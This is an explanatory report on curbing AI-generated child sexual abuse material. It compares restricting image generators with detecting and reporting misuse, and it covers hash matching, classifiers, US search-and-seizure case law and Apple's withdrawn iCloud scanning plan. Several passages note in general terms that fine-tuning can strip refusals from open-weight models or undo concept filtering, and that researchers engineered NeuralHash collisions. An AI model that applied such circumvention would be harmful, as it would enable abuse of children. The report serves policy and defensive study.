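# Preventing abuse of generative AI: limiting what a tool can make, or detecting and reporting misuse

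## The question and the points where a control can sit

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, video or other files that depict the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. In spring 2023, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove such material online, found the first examples made with generative AI, software that produces new text, pictures or video on request. The term AI-generated CSAM covers material that shows children who do not exist, material made from ordinary photographs of real children, and new scenes of children whose recorded abuse already circulates online.

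A company that offers an image generator can limit what the tool can make, such as by cleaning its training data or having it refuse certain requests (capability restriction). It can also watch for abuse and report the people responsible (detection and reporting). A company can do both, but the two approaches have different drawbacks. Restriction affects everyone who uses the tool, including people with lawful reasons to want a picture of a child. It also identifies nobody, so a person whose request fails can try another tool. Detection can lead police to an offender or a child in danger, but only if the company examines what its users upload, type and receive. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline, leans towards prevention. In its policy paper series, *Briefly*, NCMEC expects prevention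 to win wider support than surveillance and reporting because of people's concerns about privacy.

### Scale

The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Most show girls and children aged seven to 13. The number of AI-generated videos the IWF found grew faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (IWF, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*).

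The trend is less smooth than the headline figures. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, up 14% from 2024. If only 13 of the 2024 items were videos, about 7,000 were still images, so the number of stills probably fell in 2025 before rising again. The counts also depend on where analysts look, and one person can produce many pictures of the same child. AI-generated images made up only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, which gives a slightly higher count of 4,586 AI-generated images for that year. NCMEC counts reports instead of images. Its AI-related total rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, partly because more AI companies had begun to report, according to NCMEC's *Briefly* paper on AI-generated CSAM.

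### The evidence on harm

The harm with the best evidence is to real children whose pictures someone has altered. Under-18s in the UK can use a service called Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down, and since 2025 they have been able to say if they believe an image is fake. They said so in 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal threshold for CSAM in 268 of the 2026 reports and 221 of the 2025 reports. The children themselves judged whether an image was fake, and the fakes include ordinary photo editing as well as AI. In a US survey, one in 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been the victim of a deepfake nude, a figure that Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) cite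 in *Position*, a paper on the technical problems of preventing AI-generated CSAM.

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, review the wider evidence and distinguish seven kinds of harm. Besides the depiction of real children, they cover:

- coercion, grooming and sexual extortion
- the normalisation of abuse
- a possible path into offending
- the use of these tools by young people against their peers
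- the burden on investigators
- a commercial market for the material

The evidence for these harms is uneven. Among financial extortion reports where the tactics were clear, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child. According to the review, nobody yet knows whether AI-generated images cause a distinct pattern of trauma, but the known effects of circulating abuse images, including post-traumatic stress, shame and self-blame, will almost certainly persist when someone multiplies or alters those images. Much of the survey evidence comes from Thorn, a US non-profit that builds child-protection technology and employs Portnoff.

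Before the present generation of image models, philosophers such as Moen and Sterri explored the counterargument that material involving no real child may harm nobody, and might even serve some people as a substitute for worse offences. The premise that no real child is involved is false for altered photographs. It is also doubtful for wholly synthetic pictures, because LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, contained links to real CSAM.

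The claim about substitution is harder to settle. Some population studies associate wider access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues counter with a 2022 study of people who use CSAM, in which more frequent use and more extreme material were associated with a greater likelihood of seeking contact with children. None of these studies was a controlled experiment or isolated AI-generated material, so the question of escalation remains open. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that the burden of proof lies with those who call the material harmless, but allow that researchers might one day study some carefully controlled alternative for people trying not to offend.

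However that dispute ends, police who receive a realistic picture have to work out whether the child in it exists and needs help, which takes time from other cases. IWF analysts say they often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim it depicts.

### From training data to police report

In a single request, a user signs in to an image generator, uploads a photograph, types an instruction and receives a new picture. The company can place a control at seven points, two of which come before the user arrives.

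The earliest point is the **training data**. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges that matches the instruction. They learn to do this from huge collections of captioned images, often gathered from the web with little cleaning. A developer can remove known CSAM, all adult sexual material, or every picture of a child. Removing a whole subject is called concept filtering. Removing only CSAM may not be enough, because a model trained on both harmless pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to combine them. Cleaning the data is a form of restriction, although a developer who finds CSAM there can also report it. That report would concern the source of the file rather than a user of the finished tool.

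Training produces a file of numbers, the **model weights**, which determine how the model responds to a request. Developers can restrict the model by training it further to refuse abusive requests or by trying to erase a concept it has learned. Kale and colleagues caution that current erasure methods give only probabilistic guarantees and are vulnerable to adversarial requests.

When someone uses the tool, software can check the **uploaded picture**, the **prompt** (the typed instruction) and the **output** (the finished picture) before the user sees it. Each check can serve as restriction, detection or both, depending on what the company does when the check comes back positive. The company restricts the tool if it blocks the request and keeps no record, and detects a possible offence if it lets the request through and alerts a reviewer. It can do both with the same software by blocking the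 request, recording it and reviewing it.

Controls on the **account** can also both limit and detect misuse. A company can slow down or suspend a user, and it can look for patterns that no single request reveals, such as repeated attempts to get round a refusal. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy recommendations, includes both, with human review of high-risk cases.

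A **report to the authorities** belongs only to detection and reporting. US law requires providers to report CSAM, but a report helps only if it is actionable, meaning police can use it to identify or locate a suspect or victim. OpenAI recommends that reports identify the suspect's account, include the file and the prompt, give times and likely location, and state whether the material appears to be AI-generated. Many reports omit this last detail, so investigators have to determine it themselves.

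### Hash matching and classifiers

Most of these checks rely on one of two techniques. Hash matching compares a file with material already identified. A program converts the file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and looks for that string on a list. A cryptographic hash, the simplest kind, finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records a picture's visual pattern, so a resized or recompressed copy produces nearly the same string, and the program accepts a match when the two strings differ by less than a set amount. Companies can get hash lists from bodies such as NCMEC without holding the images, which matters because the law generally forbids them to possess CSAM. Hash matching makes few mistakes, but it cannot find a picture that nobody has listed.

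A classifier is a model that developers train on labelled examples to estimate how likely a new picture or prompt is to belong to a category. It gives a score, and the company sets the threshold above which it will act. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent material.

Because abuse is rare among the files a large service handles, even a small error rate matters. Suppose a service checks ten million pictures, of which 100 are abusive, and its classifier finds 90 of them. If its false positive rate, the share of innocent items it wrongly flags, is one in a thousand, it will also flag about 10,000 innocent pictures, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged pictures will be abusive. A mistaken refusal deprives a user of one picture, but a mistaken report could bring the police to an innocent person's door, so a company can reasonably block at a classifier score at which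 it should not report without human review.

Accurate classifiers for this purpose are also hard to build. Most organisations have no lawful access to CSAM to train on, and Kale and colleagues note that there is no public benchmark on which those with access could compare results.

### Closed and open-weight models

The example so far has involved a closed model, which runs only on its provider's servers, so the provider receives every request. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and alter it. The developer then sees no prompts or pictures and has no account to suspend. A developer can ship a filter with the model, but whoever runs the model can switch the filter off.

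The remaining controls are those the developer built into the weights, and fine-tuning can change them too. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Artists use it to teach a model a style, and developers use it to make a model refuse harmful requests. Other people use it to remove those refusals, or to teach a model the likeness of a particular child. Cretu, Kireev, Abdalla and colleagues found in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) that fine-tuning can even restore what concept filtering took out.

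| Control point | Restriction or detection | After a user downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mainly restriction | Still has an effect, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Model weights | Restriction | Still has an effect, but fine-tuning can undo it |
| Uploaded picture, prompt, output | Either or both | Works only if the person running the model allows it |
| Account | Either or both | No account exists |
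| Report to the authorities | Detection | The developer sees nothing to report |

Open-source models limit what detection by AI companies can achieve. Kale and colleagues state that most AI-generated abusive material now comes from these models, though they give no percentage. If they are right, even a perfect reporting system at every closed provider would miss most of this material, at least until someone uploads it to a service that checks for it.

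### Hosting and generating

Services were checking uploads before image generators existed, and their methods only partly apply to generators. A storage service receives a file that its user already has, so it can refuse to keep the file and report the user, but it cannot prevent the picture from being made. Because copies of the same pictures circulate widely, a hash list can catch many of them. Analysts can add realistic AI-generated images to such a list once they have found them, as the IWF does.

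Hash matching can't detect a newly generated file, because its hash isn't on any list. It can still stop a user from uploading known CSAM for the tool to alter. But it can't flag a school photograph, which is on no list and is innocent until the tool changes it. To catch that misuse, the provider has to judge the prompt and the picture together, or inspect the output.

The main advantage of restriction is that the provider of a generator can act before any abusive picture exists. This also complicates reporting, because a refused request leaves police with an attempt and no image. OpenAI therefore asks US states to make clear in their laws that intentionally trying to create CSAM through a prompt is a crime, even when the company's safeguards have blocked the attempt.

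## Scanning uploads in photo storage and social media

Once a picture of abuse is online, people keep copying it for years. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* mentions one child whose images have circulated for two decades and appeared more than 1.4 million times in files sent to the organisation. Upload scanning, which automatically checks the files users send to a service, began as a way to stop this copying.

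Microsoft's research arm and Hany Farid, then a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, developed a perceptual hash called PhotoDNA to catch resized copies of known abuse images as well as exact ones. Microsoft (2009) announced it that December and donated it to NCMEC. According to the company's *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013), the program converts a picture to black and white, scales it to a standard size, divides it into squares and gives each square a number that represents its shading. The numbers form a signature, which the program compares with the signatures of known abuse images, but it can't recognise what a picture shows.

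Microsoft had spent millions of dollars developing PhotoDNA, and the donation spared other companies that expense. By May 2011 Microsoft was using it in its search engine Bing, storage service SkyDrive and email service Hotmail, and Facebook had chosen it too, according to The Dartmouth's *Facebook chooses Farid's photo recognition tool* (2011).

A matching program's usefulness depends on its list of hashes. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies, since a mistaken entry would produce the same false alarm at every service that used the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Some companies also use the IWF's list, and Google keeps its own. Matching also works on video. Google's CSAI Match flags a video if any part of it matches a known one.

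Larger companies later added classifiers to find abuse images that were not yet on any list of known images. When a reviewer confirms that an image shows abuse, the company can hash it and share the hash, so other services can detect copies without a classifier.

Scanning uploads requires people to review the matches. One company that switched on PhotoDNA found so many matches in 90 minutes, many of them false, that its few moderators would have needed eight months to review them, according to *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024). This Stanford Internet Observatory study drew on interviews with 66 people, including staff at online platforms and NCMEC, police officers and lawyers.

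### From an upload to a police officer

A match can pass through several organizations and take a year to lead to an arrest, as a case in Washington, D.C., shows. In 2020 Stephen Johnson uploaded more than 200 abuse videos to Google Drive, Google's storage service. CSAI Match flagged them that October and sent NCMEC 19 reports with the files attached. No Google employee had opened Johnson's files, though staff had viewed the known videos from which Google built its list. NCMEC's computers added the results of an automatic search and passed the reports to one of the 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which coordinate this work among American police. The task force referred the case to the Washington police, where a detective opened three or four of the videos in December and then obtained warrants for the Google account and Johnson's home. Officers arrested Johnson in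 October 2021, and a jury later convicted him. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, upheld the conviction in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026).

Investigations can also be misdirected. In September 2019 Google's software matched all 156 files that Nico Lowers had uploaded to a new account, according to the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (2026). NCMEC traced the internet address to the wrong county in Virginia, and the sheriff's office there did not act on the report for about six months. Police in the right city then searched a house where a couple lived with two children aged eight and 13. They took ten devices and found no CSAM on them. The investigation reached Lowers 14 months after the upload, and only after the father mentioned an older son who had moved to North Carolina.

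In both cases the scan was quick and apparently correct. The delays came afterwards, when people had to find out who was behind an account and whether they could lawfully look at the evidence.

### A duty to report, but not to search

American companies have had to report CSAM since 1998. The present rule, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, dates from 2008 and applies once a provider has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. It does not require providers to search for such offences. A company that never searches will therefore have little to report and can still comply with the law. The messaging service Telegram, which does not search for CSAM according to Grossman and colleagues, sent no reports to the CyberTipline in 2023.

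Congress had a constitutional reason not to require companies to search. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and courts generally consider a search without a warrant unreasonable. The amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches on its own initiative. But if a law compelled the company to search, or encouraged it so strongly that the search was no longer really voluntary, judges could treat the company as an agent of the state. Its millions of automatic scans would then count as government searches without a warrant, and courts would normally exclude the resulting evidence. Grossman and colleagues call a legal duty to search both unconstitutional and self-defeating.

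Courts have repeatedly rejected defendants' argument that companies already act as agents of the state. Judges point to the clause about searching and to the companies' commercial motives, since few customers want to use a service with a reputation for harbouring abuse images. Wisconsin's Supreme Court unanimously took the same view of Google's scanning, according to Courthouse News.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC is a government entity, or at least acts as an agent of the government. The court ruled that NCMEC had needed a warrant to open an email and four attached images that an online provider had reported. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion.

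The ruling also affects the advice NCMEC can give companies, not just the opening of files. If NCMEC told companies what to look for, it could turn their voluntary searches into government searches. At the time of the Stanford study, its staff explained in introductory calls what makes a report useful but avoided putting the advice in writing, so a company could lose it when the employee who took the call left.

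The same reasoning would probably apply to a law that ordered an AI company to search its users' prompts for evidence of crime. A law that required the company to clean its training data would not raise this difficulty, because it would not involve any user's files or messages.

### When police need a warrant

Under the private-search doctrine, police can repeat a search that a private party, such as a company, has already made without getting a warrant, provided they go no further. The leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), concerned a parcel that FedEx employees had opened before calling in federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could examine it again without a warrant because they were virtually certain to learn nothing important beyond what the employees had already found.

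If a Google employee has opened a file, police can open it too. The harder question is whether police can open a file that nobody at Google has opened, but whose hash matches a picture that an employee once viewed in someone else's account. Six federal appeals courts have ruled on this question and split evenly.

The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits do not require a warrant. In *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that a computer had merely saved one person from having to confirm what another had already concluded. This argument depends on the match being reliable, and the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had both stressed the "near-perfect accuracy" of hash matching.

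The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), and the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth Circuit in *Lowers* later agreed. These judges compare an unopened file to a sealed envelope, whose contents nobody can know for certain without looking inside. They add that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so an employee who viewed a stranger's copy did not end the suspect's privacy in his own. The Fourth Circuit also noted that it had no evidence of how often Google's program matches two different files, although the trial judge had called the program "exceedingly reliable".

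The judges in *Johnson* declined to take a side in the existing split. All the earlier appeals concerned exact matches, whereas CSAI Match also flags altered copies and videos that include other material. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had extended the doctrine to inexact matches. Perceptual hashing is designed to find inexact matches, so whether the doctrine covers them may matter more than the split.

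A suspect doesn't necessarily go free when police search without a required warrant. Both Johnson and Lowers lost their appeals. In *Johnson*, the detective had relied in good faith on a magistrate judge's advice that no warrant was necessary. In *Lowers*, the court found the later evidence too weakly linked to the illegal search to justify excluding it.

The greater practical problem is delay. Because of *Ackerman* and *Wilson*, NCMEC no longer opens a reported file unless the company indicates that an employee has viewed it or that it was publicly available. Many police forces, whatever their jurisdiction, also get a warrant before opening a file that no one has viewed. The officers in the Stanford study had not heard of a judge refusing one, but the applications slow down the search for the most urgent cases. A company can avoid the delay by having staff look at every file before reporting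 it, but this costs money and exposes more people to the images, which is why many companies automated their reports.

### What happens to 21 million reports

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million files attached. Nearly all the reports came from online services, and five companies submitted more than three-quarters of them. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger.

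These numbers measure how much companies look for and report, and are a poor guide to how many children are being abused. A single offender can generate hundreds of reports. Of the files companies sent in 2025, only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos were unique. The number of reports was far higher in 2023, at 36.2 million, but the fall since then doesn't necessarily mean there is less abuse, because NCMEC has begun allowing companies to report copies of the same viral meme in batches.

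Most reports do not lead to an arrest. Two estimates of the share that do, among reports sent to the American task forces, are 5% and 7.6%. One comes from testimony to Congress and the other from a police officer whom Grossman and colleagues interviewed. Another officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child facing sexual extortion. These figures are rough, but even a few per cent of several hundred thousand reports would mean thousands of children helped or offenders arrested. People throughout the reporting system told the researchers that the system was worth preserving.

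Grossman and colleagues found that officers struggle both with the volume of reports and with deciding which to pursue first. Two reports may each describe one person uploading one known image, but investigating one leads nowhere, while investigating the other uncovers a person who is abusing a child. Officers can't tell the two apart from the reports alone. In one case, a report about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. A detective who handles 2,000 reports a year can't investigate each one closely enough to identify such cases.

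Poor reports make the choice harder. Some companies gave the IP address of a user's last login instead of the one used for the upload. Others left out the file or didn't mark a widely shared meme as one, so an officer might get a warrant and then find a picture that thousands of people had shared in outrage or as a tasteless joke. One local officer called 90% of the reports he received "garbage", although an officer in a better-resourced department said very few of the reports he received were unusable. The researchers spoke to only eight people with experience of American law enforcement, so these remarks illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how common it is.

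Companies also have a reason to report too much. If moderators can't tell whether a person in an explicit picture is 17 or 22, an unnecessary report costs the company almost nothing, but a failure to report could bring a large fine. Police then have to sort through the extra reports.

Congress changed some of these rules in May 2024 with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act). Companies must now keep the material they report for a year instead of 90 days, a period that had often expired before an officer reached the case. They must also report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. According to Thorn, the maximum fine for knowingly failing to report rose from $150,000–$300,000 to $600,000–$1 million, depending on the company's size.

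Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Much of the increase came from the wider duty, which covers crimes that companies previously did not have to report. The higher fines give companies a stronger reason to report real abuse, but also to report doubtful cases.

Improving the reports depends more on the companies. In *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Pfefferkorn, one of the Stanford researchers, welcomed the longer retention period and a new free reporting guide from the Tech Coalition, an industry group. She still wanted companies to put more staff and engineering time into completing the forms properly, and police to publish how many reports they investigate and prosecute.

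In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports still lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. Of the companies that sent at least 100 reports, 12 had this problem in more than half of theirs, and four of those 12 were AI businesses. A senator has since launched an inquiry into report quality, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants for failures to adequately report*.

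### False alarms and a father's photographs

At this scale, hash matching and classifiers produce very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a service scans one billion images, of which 1,000 are illegal. A classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate will find 950 of the illegal images and also flag about one million innocent ones. Only about one flag in 1,050 will be correct.

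The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of images that are illegal, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. When illegal images are rare, *f* must be about as small as *p* for even half the flags to be correct. In this example, that means the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent image in a million.

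If the same service used hash matching, and 800 of the 1,000 illegal images were copies of listed ones, PhotoDNA's reported detection rate of about 98% (The Washington Times, 2010) would give 784 correct matches. A false match rate of one in 100 million, assumed for comparison, would add about ten false matches.

| Illustration: one billion images, 1,000 of them illegal | Classifier | Hash matching |
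|---|---|---|
| Illegal images found | 950 | 784 |
| Illegal images missed | 50 | 216 |
| Innocent images flagged | About 1,000,000 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 0.1% | About 99% |

Hash matching produces far fewer false alarms, but it misses every new image, including any that shows ongoing abuse. In practice, the false match rate also depends on how close a match the company requires. The company with eight months of PhotoDNA results to review evidently had a much higher rate than the one assumed here.

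A service can make a classifier more useful by narrowing what it scans. If it checks only accounts in which hash matching has already found CSAM, and one in 100 images in those accounts is illegal, about nine in ten of the images the same classifier flags will be illegal. But the service will miss people who have only new material, such as someone who photographs their own victim and never downloads a known image.

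Human review can remove many false alarms, but not all. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google, whose classifier flagged them. Two days later Google disabled his account, cutting off his email, contacts, stored photos and phone number. Kashmir Hill, who identified him only as Mark, reported in *The New York Times* in August 2022 that a moderator would have checked the flagged pictures before Google reported him.

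The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for Mark's search and location history, messages and files. Their investigator concluded that no crime had taken place. Google refused to restore the account even after Mark told the company that police had cleared him. Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had lost his account in much the same way.

A more accurate classifier might not have helped either man. The software had correctly detected a picture of a naked child, but it could not tell from the picture alone that the reason for taking it was innocent. US law does not ban every nude picture of a child. To decide whether one is illegal, courts consider its focus, its setting and whether it was designed to arouse a viewer. But a provider has to report even *apparent* CSAM, which the Fourth Circuit interprets to include debatable cases, so Google had a legal reason to send a doubtful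 photo to NCMEC. The reporting duty did not require Google to close the account, or to keep it closed once the police had explained the picture.

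## Apple's withdrawn scanning plan and its limited image generator

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known CSAM in iCloud Photos, the service that backs up photos from Apple devices. Google and other companies already did this on their own servers, where they could read every file. Apple wanted to find abuse images without seeing anything else in a user's library. Its plan would probably not have flagged the San Francisco father's photographs, which Google's classifier had flagged that February, because they were not on any list of known abuse images.

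Apple never switched the scanning system on. Three years later it released Image Playground, an image generator limited to cartoon-like styles. It has since removed that limit.

### How the plan worked

Apple (2021) described the design in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. Child-safety organisations would supply hashes of abuse images they had identified. Apple would keep only the hashes that at least two organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently. It would encrypt this list and build it into the operating system, so every iPhone worldwide would hold the same copy.

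When a user uploaded a photo to iCloud, the phone would have computed the photo's fingerprint with NeuralHash, Apple's own perceptual hash. Like other hash matching, the system would have missed any new abuse image, whether it came from a camera or an AI tool.

The phone would compare the fingerprint with the list, but it could not determine whether the fingerprint matched, because Apple had blinded the list by scrambling the hashes with a secret that only its servers held. The phone would encrypt the result and a low-resolution copy of the photo in a package called a safety voucher, then upload the voucher with the photo.

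Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers only after an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. The method is a kind of private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists share without showing each other the rest. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that Apple's version reveals the shared items only if there are enough of them. The phone splits a decryption key into many shares and puts one in each voucher. The server can extract a share only from a voucher whose photo matches the list, and too few shares reveal nothing about the key. The phone also mixes in dummy vouchers so that Apple can't count the matches in an account below the threshold.

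Once an account passed the threshold, Apple would check the low-resolution copies with a different hash, and an employee would then review them. Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC only if the employee confirmed that the pictures showed abuse. This review might have spared police some of the warrant disputes that follow fully automated reports.

### What a threshold does to false accusations

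Suppose an account holds *n* innocent photos, and each has a probability *p* of falsely matching the list. If the errors are independent of one another, the number of false matches follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* false matches is:

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* photos from *n*. Adding this up for every *k* from the threshold *t* upwards gives the chance that Apple wrongly flags the account. When *p* is tiny and *n* is large, the Poisson formula gives almost the same answer with less work. If *λ* = *np* is the expected number of false matches, and is much smaller than *t*, the chance of reaching the threshold is approximately:

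*λ*^*t* × *e*^(−*λ*) / *t*!

Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not CSAM and found three false matches. It found none in a separate set of about 500,000 adult pornographic images. To set the threshold it assumed a much worse error rate, one in a million, which gives these results:

| Innocent photos in the account | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 30 |
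|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1% | About 4 × 10⁻⁹³ |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | About 10% | About 3 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | About 63% | About 1 × 10⁻³³ |

If a single match were enough to flag an account, about one in ten people with 100,000 photos would be wrongly flagged. With a threshold of 30 matches, the chance of wrongly flagging an account is far below Apple's stated limit of one in a trillion. By the same formula, a threshold of 15 would have met that limit for a library of a million photos. Apple arrived at 30 by assuming that every library was larger than the largest one it stored.

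Apple's assumed error rate was about 33 times the measured one, although Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. The discrepancy hardly matters, because even if the true rate were ten in a million, someone with 100,000 photos would face a risk of only about 10⁻³³.

The assumption of independence matters much more. People often take several nearly identical shots of one scene, and a perceptual hash is supposed to treat nearly identical pictures alike. In an extreme case, a library of 100,000 photos would consist entirely of bursts of 30, and the photos in each burst would either all match or all fail to match. Each of the roughly 3,300 bursts would have a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so the risk to the account would rise to about one in 300. No real library looks like this, but a little clustering is enough to make the figures in the last column meaningless.

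Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit, also questioned whether NeuralHash treats all kinds of picture uniformly, since outsiders knew nothing about the photos in Apple's main test. If one person's photos resemble listed images in composition, *p* is higher for that person's whole library. The formula also assumes that errors happen by chance and that nobody is trying to cause them. Apple's real protection in all these cases was the employee who would look at the pictures.

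The threshold would also have kept Apple from learning anything about a person who stored 20 known abuse images. A company that waited for 30 matches would not have sent the single-image report described in the Stanford study, which led to five arrests.

### The dispute over scanning on the phone

Critics mostly accepted the cryptography but worried about who would control the list and what else the software might one day look for. Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, feared that governments could use the system for mass surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). A government might, for example, demand that Apple add a banned political image to the list.

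Apple replied that a hash supplied by organisations in only one country would never reach the list. Because every phone would carry the same list, Apple could not send a special list to a dissident's phone. It would publish a fingerprint of the list so that auditors could check it. If an innocent image got through, the reviewer would see that it wasn't CSAM and file no report. Apple promised to refuse any government request to widen the search.

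These safeguards would have made it hard to misuse the system in secret, but they would have offered less protection against an open legal demand. A legislature could require Apple to use a national list and report whatever matched it, and Apple would then have to obey or leave the country. Apple accepts in its analysis that a tampered list could do harm if someone also coerced the reviewers.

Another objection concerned engineered collisions, in which someone alters a harmless picture until it has the same hash as a listed one. An attacker might plant such pictures in another person's library. The worry was realistic, since within weeks of the announcement programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple planned to address this with the second hash, which it would run on its own servers before any employee saw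 the pictures. Educated Guesswork, the blog of the security engineer Eric Rescorla, describes this check as a way to reduce the number of false matches that reach reviewers. An attacker would have had to fool two different hashes and then a human reviewer to get an innocent person reported, which would have been harder than just wasting the reviewers' time.

In October 2021, Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers made the broadest case against the plan in *Bugs in our Pockets*. The paper examined what they call client-side scanning, meaning any search that runs on a person's own device. A search on a company's server reaches only what a user has chosen to send, while a phone also holds messages, notes and pictures that its owner has never shared. Apple planned to check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, and none if the user had turned iCloud Photos off. Abelson and colleagues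 regarded that limit as a policy choice that a later law or software update could remove. They added that offenders could study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it, so police might gain little.

Apple would have learned much less about photos being uploaded to iCloud under its design than it would from ordinary server scanning, so it had the better argument on privacy in the narrow sense. Critics relied mainly on a prediction about what governments would demand once every phone contained a scanner, which no cryptographic design could disprove.

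### Withdrawal and criticism

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, telling *WIRED* that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. At the same time, it offered users end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos. Apple can't scan photos encrypted this way on its servers, because only the user's devices hold the keys. But the option is off by default, and Apple holds the keys to the photos of users who don't turn it on, so encryption alone doesn't explain why Apple doesn't scan those photos.

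Apple gave fuller reasons for withdrawing the plan in August 2023, in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group. Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning privately stored photos would create new openings for data thieves. He also warned that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and demands to search encrypted messages. Two years earlier, Apple had told critics that its safeguards addressed this danger. In *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, the law professor Eric Goldman gives the more practical reason that NeuralHash apparently wasn't as good as PhotoDNA.

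The Heat Initiative called the withdrawal disappointing and asked Apple to find and remove known abuse images from iCloud. In 2024 the NSPCC, a British children's charity, said that police in England and Wales had linked Apple's services to 337 abuse-image offences in one year. Apple sent NCMEC only 267 reports worldwide in 2023.

Apple kept one feature from its 2021 announcement. On a child's account, a classifier on the phone can detect a sexually explicit picture and warn the child before they open or send it. Apple does not learn of this, and nobody receives a report. The warning may help a child who is being groomed or pressured, but it has no effect on an adult who stores abuse images.

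### The lawsuits of 2026

West Virginia sued Apple on 19 February 2026 in a state court in Mason County. The West Virginia Attorney General said it was the first such case brought by a government body and contrasted Apple's 267 reports with 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. The gap reflects Apple's lack of scanning, but also the difference between private photo storage and Meta's huge social networks.

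The state's claims against Apple are strict liability for defective design, negligence, public nuisance, and violations of its consumer protection law. It objects to Apple's encryption, Apple's decision to abandon its detection tools, and the lack of a built-in way for users to report CSAM. It wants damages and an order requiring Apple to detect CSAM.

The attorney general also says that Apple described itself internally as the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". JURIST's *West Virginia attorney general sues Apple over encryption, child pornography* (2026) attributes the 2020 remark to one employee, Apple's head of fraud. It suggests that at least one senior employee saw a serious problem, but it does not measure how much CSAM iCloud holds.

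According to Legal Newsline, Apple argues that a state can't impose a duty to search that Congress chose not to impose, and that such a duty would conflict with the Fourth Amendment. The Fourth Amendment argument is awkward for the state because an order to scan could make Apple an agent of the government and so weaken the prosecutions the order was meant to produce.

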